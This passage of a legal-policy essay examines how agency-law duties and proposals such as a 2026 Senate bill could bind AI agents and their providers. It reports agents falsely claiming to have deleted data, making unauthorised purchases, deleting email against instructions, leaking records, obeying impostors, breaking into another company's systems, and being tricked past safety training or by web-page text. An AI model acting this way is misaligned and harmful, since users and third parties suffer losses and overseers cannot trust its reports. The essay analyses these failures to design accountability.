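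The model for a prudent user rule is the prudent investor rule in US trust law, which many states have adopted. It requires trustees to invest according to modern portfolio theory, which weighs a portfolio's expected return against its risk. Trustees then don't have to work out what each beneficiary would enjoy. But the rule ignores unusual preferences, so a trustee need not sell shares in companies that a beneficiary objects to politically. A prudent user rule could have the same fault, since people differ widely in, for example, how much privacy they want.

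Other fiduciaries, such as company directors, face a more lenient test. Directors are generally not liable for an honest business decision that turns out badly, and anyone who sues them must show bad faith or impropriety. Zmeta's lawyers would have a better chance under that test.

OpenAI has made a commitment on the point at issue in Zmeta's trial. In March 2026, it said it intended to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. But it would still need a way to tell useful time from wasted time, and a prudent user rule would have to supply one.

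The standard for an AI agent that books travel or manages a calendar is less clear. Section 8.08 compares agents with others "in similar circumstances". If that meant other AI agents, the standard would be low whenever they all shared a fault, and it would change with each new release. Cheong and colleagues argue that no proper baseline exists. Licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes and insurers have established over decades what a competent broker or surgeon does. Benchmarks rank AI models against each other, but a court can't tell from them which errors are acceptable.

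An alternative is to compare the software with a competent human doing the same job. This would work for booking travel, where customers already know what to expect. A company that advertised expert service could be held to the higher standard for agents who claim special skill. The comparison would work less well for jobs that no human does, such as monitoring thousands of prices at once.

### Whether today's agents could meet the duties

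Cheong and colleagues also argue that current AI agents lack abilities that the duties depend on. They say disclosure under §8.11 requires an agent to know what it knows and how it reached a conclusion. Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers, and their written reasoning can omit what actually influenced them. Models are also poor at estimating costs. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text, and Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bai and colleagues in which the same model's token use varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same coding task.

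Part of this argument relies on a stricter standard for software than the law sets for people. Section 8.11 requires reasonable efforts to pass on material facts, and a human estate agent cannot fully explain a hunch about a buyer either. A complete log of searches, prices and purchases would give the user many of those facts without relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. A false report of what the agent has done is a more serious problem than an incomplete explanation of why it did it.

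Shapira and colleagues documented such reports in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of deployed agents that Cheong and colleagues draw on heavily. One agent told people it had deleted information that it still held. Others gave private records to people with no right to them, did drastic damage to complete small tasks, or obeyed impostors. A human agent who did these things could breach the duties of disclosure, confidentiality, care and obedience.

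Case studies show that such failures happen but not how often. Desai and Riedl point out that malicious users prompted the malicious acts in this study, often with considerable effort, and that some attempts failed, so the cases are weaker evidence about everyday use. Still, an AI agent that gives its user's files to a persistent stranger has failed that user, just as a secretary would have failed a client.

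For evidence on ordinary tasks, Cheong and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser and colleagues ran 14 leading agents on standard benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues report that accuracy had improved over the previous 18 months, but reliability had not improved as much. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. In some cases, larger models were worse at distinguishing tasks they could solve from those they could not.

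Accuracy scores can hide how unpredictable an agent is. Two agents might each score 80 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80, so its user can learn which jobs to give it. The second has an 80 per cent chance on every task, so if its user gives it the same job each week, it has only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding five weeks in a row. A duty of care is easier to apply to the first agent, because its user can be warned about its weak points.

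On obedience, Cheong and colleagues cite several tests in which models missed more instructions as constraints multiplied or conversations grew longer. In one, reasoning models scored below 25 per cent at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. AI agents also have trouble telling who is giving an instruction, because the model processes the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of input.

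Models also carry out harmful requests they should refuse, because users can get around their safety training. Cheong and colleagues describe this as a failure of obedience too, and state that an agent who follows an unlawful instruction breaches its duty. Section 8.09 requires agents to comply only with lawful instructions. They may refuse unlawful ones, but the section does not make obeying them a breach of duty to the principal who gave them. An agent who obeys may still commit a crime or owe damages to the person harmed. Cheong and colleagues cite a California appeal decision for their stronger claim, which would have to rest on case law, not on §8.09 alone. The main reason to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders is to protect other people.

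The studies show that the agents tested were too erratic for a user to rely on them unsupervised where an error would have serious consequences. They do not show that AI agents cannot meet these duties, because human agents also make mistakes and §8.08 does not require perfection. Cheong and colleagues expect that the failures may look different within a year.

### Limits built into the software

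Desai and Riedl offer a more optimistic answer to the legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Noam Kolt, who worry about AI agents that run up huge bills or act in ways their users cannot monitor. Desai and Riedl agree that legal penalties will not discipline software, which does not fear losing money. They propose using agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and argue that software engineering can guard against some of them more firmly than the law restrains a person.

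Desai and Riedl's main example is the application programming interface, or API, through which one program sends requests to another. The API specifies what a request must contain, and the receiving program can reject it. Desai and Riedl imagine a historian, Marla, who asks an AI agent to buy books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other (a book about flies reached that price on Amazon in 2011). The agent places the order, the shop's software contacts the card company's, and the card company declines the payment because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. The agent then reports that it could not buy the book.

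A person with a spending limit of $500 can sign a contract for $600 and face the consequences later, but an AI agent whose only means of payment is a card capped at $500 cannot spend the extra $100. The software limit is therefore stronger than the legal one for this part of the duty of obedience.

But a credit limit can allow purchases the user would refuse. If the book had cost $4,000 and Marla's limit were $5,000, the payment would have gone through even if she would never have agreed to it. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to request permission before any significant action, but it once bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without asking. The reporter learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. An API can check an amount or a password but not whether a purchase was sensible, so it does little to enforce the duty of care.

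These barriers are also weaker when an agent operates a computer directly, as a person would. Desai and Riedl discuss OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's machine and can execute any command the user could type. A security researcher at Meta found that it deleted messages, ignoring her instructions about archiving email. In such cases, Desai and Riedl rely on websites' checks on identity and payment, and on developers' training of the model. They also expect shops to turn away agents that cause too many returns and disputed payments.

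They want developers to train agents to judge when to ask about a task's scope at the start and when to seek confirmation before acting. Asking at every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. Marla's agent needed to ask only one question, about her budget, before it started looking.

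## Who is bound when the agent is not a legal person

Only a legal person can be a principal or an agent. Section 1.04 of the Restatement counts as persons individuals, governmental bodies, organisations that can hold rights and incur obligations, and any other entity with that capacity. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the official comment on this section, which classifies computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Animals and inanimate objects are in the same class. The comment includes the words "at present", so its drafters left some room for change.

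In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott compares a program that makes deals on its own to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, agency law treats the user like the user of any other faulty machine. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who causes harm while off on private business, but the user of a program has no such defence. The official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model for state laws, also describes an "electronic agent" as a tool, even though the program can act without human review.

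Under this rule, the *Washington Post* reporter whose AI agent bought eggs without asking is worse off than someone whose human assistant did the same. The shop would probably keep its money either way. But a human assistant who placed the order without permission would have breached §8.09 and would owe the reporter compensation. A tool can't be liable, so the reporter would need a claim against the company that provided it.

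The rule also leaves open whose tool the software is. Desai and Riedl mention a case where Air Canada's customer-service software promised a price that the airline did not want to offer, and the airline was liable. The company was plainly using the program to deal with a customer. A shopping agent is harder to classify, because the customer may be using the company's program to shop, or the company may be using its own program to shop for the customer. The company could be the customer's legal agent only under the second description.

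### Three parts of being bound

Someone bound by a legal duty is normally the person the rule is addressed to, is able to follow it, and must answer for a breach. All three are true of a human estate agent, so lawyers rarely need to separate them.

With an AI agent, the party the law addresses, the party that follows the rule and the party that pays for a breach need not be the same. Software that compares prices can follow a rule against favouring sponsors, at least some of the time, even if no law addresses the software. The company behind it can pay for a breach even if none of its staff knew about the purchase. Proposals for regulating AI agents differ mainly in how they divide these three roles between the software and the company.

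### Duties for the company

Genasci Smith and colleagues, in their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, would place a duty of loyalty on companies, both the developer that trains the underlying model and the deployer that offers the agent to users. They doubt that courts will impose this duty under existing law, because agency requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. They therefore treat agency law as a template for legislation.

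Their account of control is stricter than the Restatement's, which requires the principal to have a right of control. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), which DeMott discusses, a sponsor had given $8,000 to the operator of a website. The sponsor was not the operator's principal because their agreement gave it no right to control what he published. The user of a shopping agent has more control than the sponsor had, since the user can tell the agent what to buy and when to stop. The user cannot tell the company how to train its models, but a client can be an estate agency's principal without choosing the agency's staff.

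The company's agreement may be harder to establish, since the consumer terms Greenwood surveyed accepted no duty of loyalty, but the terms alone would not settle the matter. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature, which buys goods from other companies' websites for a shopper, looks more like representation than a chatbot's product suggestions do. A court could find agency in such a case, but a statute would remove the uncertainty for users.

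Genasci Smith and colleagues propose at least four obligations:

- **Disclosure.** Companies should disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees or revenue sharing.
- **No harmful steering.** Companies must ensure that their agents do not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
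- **Limits on data.** Companies should use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- **Consent to serious actions.** The agent should need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, or actions in sensitive fields such as financial services.

A company can comply with some of these duties directly. It knows which sellers pay it and can disclose the payments or refuse them. It has less control over whether the agent steers users towards a partner, because a model may favour a partner for reasons that nobody at the company intended. The company can only test the agent, correct it and make such failures rare. It does have assets to pay for a breach, and a financial reason to prevent one.

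The proposal is looser than agency law in one respect. An AI agent could buy from a seller that pays a $20 commission, as long as the company disclosed the arrangement and the purchase did not materially undermine the user's interests. The user's consent would not be required outside high-stakes cases, whereas §8.06 requires a human agent's principal to consent.

The duty would also apply only while the agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. Genasci Smith and colleagues borrow this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes someone a fiduciary "to the extent" that they perform certain functions. The limit avoids the difficulty Benthall and Shekman found with general-purpose agents, because the company need not be a fiduciary for every conversation. The brief's proposed law would first cover regulated fields such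 as healthcare and finance, so its first version might not cover ordinary shopping.

### Duties written for the software

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Senate, would impose its duties on the software itself. Senator Mark Warner released it as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. According to the Senate's record, he introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

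The draft bill would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers to let users send an AI agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, hopes that independent agents could help people find the best deals and get past manipulative website design. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) wants such an agent to behave in a "fiduciary-like" way because it may have access to a user's email and credit cards.

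Under the June draft, the agent, which the bill calls a "custodial user agent", must:

- protect the user's data and use it only for the delegated service, never for advertising, profiling or sale;
- avoid acting in any way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departs from the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- use the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a like position;
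- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- obtain the user's express, specific and revocable permission before passing its authority to another company's agent, which then owes the same duties.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes similar duties in the bill as introduced, covering data, self-dealing, foreseeable harm, instructions, records and care.

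The draft's rule on self-dealing fits software badly. It forbids benefits to the "custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, but a seller's commission goes to the company. In the earlier example, the agent buys an item for $450 instead of $425 because the company earns $20. The extra $25 would probably count as foreseeable harm, and the user could reasonably have expected the cheaper offer. But if both sellers charged $425, the user would lose nothing, and the company might be able to keep the $20, which a human agent could not.

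The draft's rule on consent is stricter than agency law's. Under §8.06, an informed principal can approve a particular conflict, but no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive or limit the draft's duties. A user who wanted to exchange shopping data for a free service could not do so. Users still have some choice, because their directions help define what the agent must do. Someone who knows about the $425 offer and asks for the $450 one anyway has given a direction. The draft also lets companies charge users a fee, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the duties to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees.

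Under the draft, the company must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. It must also register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which could remove it from the register or seek penalties. The draft treats an agent's "pattern or practice" of violations as the company's own. Another clause requires the FTC to make rules for removing any company whose agent has violated the duties, and does not mention a pattern. The summary from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) mentions only repeat violations. If only repeat violations count, a company with reasonable safeguards might face no penalty for one bad purchase.

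Companies could also obtain certification from an independent body and would then be presumed to comply. This is close to the safe harbour that Benthall and Shekman thought a legislature could create, although the FTC could rebut the presumption. The draft bars certifiers that get most of their revenue from a single agent company or platform, but that rule would not exclude a certifier that got 40 per cent from one company.

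The draft's definition of a provider oddly includes users who operate an agent solely on their own behalf. Someone running open-source software at home would therefore have to register before using the new interfaces, and would be responsible for ensuring that the software was loyal to them. Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill does not cover agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as though they were the user.

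The bill does not say who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform or the agent's provider could end up paying. The bill also does not say when an agent can legally bind its user. A provider could therefore be punished under the bill for careless agents while a particular customer still has to pay for the hotel.

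### Making the software answer for itself

A legislature could go further and make the software itself liable, without giving it any rights. Maritime law has a partial precedent. DeMott notes that it sometimes holds ships themselves liable, although a ship is not a person in agency law and cannot appoint its own lawyer.

Holding a ship itself liable works because a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay a claim. An AI agent normally owns nothing, and its provider can start another copy. The law could require the provider to set aside $10,000 for each agent, which a court would use to compensate injured users. But the money would come from the provider, so the scheme would amount to compulsory insurance for the provider's liability. That might be useful, because users would not have to prove what the provider had done wrong, but it would not give the software itself a financial incentive.

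Addressing rules to software still has some practical value. In a 2000 article that Powell cites and the Restatement's notes rely on, Joseph Sommer argued that a programmed machine cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, only follows its programming, cannot be sued and has no interests of its own. Most of this remains true in law, but a language model can interpret a written rule that its developer did not translate into code, as Greenwood's test of a loyalty contract showed. A statute that requires an agent to keep records or respect a user's directions therefore gives developers a standard they can train and test it against. The penalty that makes developers do so has to fall on someone other than the agent.

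### Making the software a legal person

Powell would solve the problem by recognising autonomous systems as legal persons. He distinguishes them from automated systems, which follow a program in a predictable setting and have little ability to adapt. He argues that the Restatement's drafters had only automated systems in mind, and that personhood should depend on the moral recognition of autonomy.

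The Restatement's categories count against that test. It treats a company as a person even though a company has no mind, but it doesn't treat a dog as one, even though a dog pursues its own aims. The notes to §1.04 include one case that treated dogs as dangerous weapons under an armed-robbery statute and another that held that a dog cannot be sued. Companies, unlike dogs, have a legal framework for owning property, making contracts and appearing in court. A legislature could give software such a framework regardless of how autonomous the software was.

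Powell's fallback is to use an existing framework. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has proposed putting an autonomous system in control of a limited liability company that has no individual members. The company would be a legal person, so it could owe the duties of an agent while the system made its decisions. Whether this is possible depends on each state's law, which legislatures could amend to prevent it.

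This would create a legal person that could owe duties and be sued, but it might leave users worse off. Suppose a provider transfers its shopping agent to such a company, whose only other asset is $1,000, and a faulty purchase costs a user $5,000. The user could recover at most $1,000 from the company and would need separate grounds to sue the provider. Requiring the company to hold enough capital or insurance would reduce this risk. Even then, a company without members would have no owners to control the software.

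Desai and Riedl object to treating software as a human-like representative. They think doing so arguably helps those who want to claim that software has reached general intelligence or even consciousness. They cite Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib for the opposite view, that society should treat such systems as humans once artificial general intelligence arrives. A duty on the provider protects users whether or not the software deserves rights.

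### When several companies shape one agent

Placing the duty on "the company" is harder when several companies are involved. One company may train a model, and a travel website may build an agent on it. The website may pass part of each booking to a hotel chain's agent. If the traveller ends up in an overpriced hotel, the cause could be the model's training, an instruction from the website or something the hotel's agent sent.

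The proposals differ on who is bound. Genasci Smith and colleagues cover both developers and deployers. The June draft covers whoever "operates or offers" the agent, which would include the travel website but not necessarily the model's developer. Covering only the website gives the traveller one obvious company to claim against, and the website can seek a contribution from its suppliers. Davis Wright Tremaine already advises businesses to settle liability, security and record-keeping in their contracts with suppliers. But a small website may be unable to pay, or to negotiate with a large developer. That is a reason to let the traveller claim against the developer too when its model was at fault.

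Either approach needs evidence of who did what. Agents now often log in with their users' credentials, so a shop cannot tell agent and user apart. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital identifiers that would show who the user is, which company controls the agent and the limits of the agent's authority. A shop could then refuse an order that exceeded those limits. The June draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify or develop such standards, but Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it would not require companies to adopt them.

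### Intent, detection and penalties

Some lawmakers would rather treat an AI agent as a product than as a representative. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a September hearing at which Senator Josh Hawley said makers should answer for recklessly built agents that cause significant damage. His planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified, favoured strict liability for developers, which would not require proof of fault.

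Liability for damage would help people whom agency duties do not protect. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face was not their principal, so a duty of loyalty to users would have given it no claim. But liability for damage does little about a secret commission when the user has lost nothing. Agency law covers that case by taking away the commission. A legal system could use both kinds of rule, since they protect different people.

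Ohm also warned that hacking laws may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe this problem in the title of an article that Desai and Riedl cite, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. The problem is less serious for the duties owed to a principal, because an agent can breach them without meaning any harm. An agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, but for software a court could ask only what a reasonable person would have understood from the user's instructions.

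Detection is a harder problem. Desai and Riedl cite Noam Kolt on how hard it is for people to monitor AI agents that know more than they do. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that private lawsuits will not be enough, because a user seldom sees that an agent favoured a partner and would usually lose too little to sue.

As with the bakery's agent, the necessary penalty depends on the chance of being caught. If a company gains g from each disloyal purchase and pays a total of F when caught, with probability p, disloyalty stops being profitable when:

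F > g / p

With a $20 commission and a 10 per cent chance of detection, F must exceed $200 per purchase, far more than the commission and the user's $25 loss combined. Under the June draft, the FTC must treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine, so the total could be large enough if the agency discovers the practice.

Better detection would allow smaller penalties. At a 50 per cent chance of detection, F need only exceed $40. The draft's record-keeping duty could help if the records include the offers an agent rejected as well as its purchases. Genasci Smith and colleagues would also make companies report unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from users' instructions to the FTC, with shorter deadlines for more severe incidents. A company that had accepted a hidden commission would have little reason to report itself, so the FTC would also need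 to test agents by making purchases through them.
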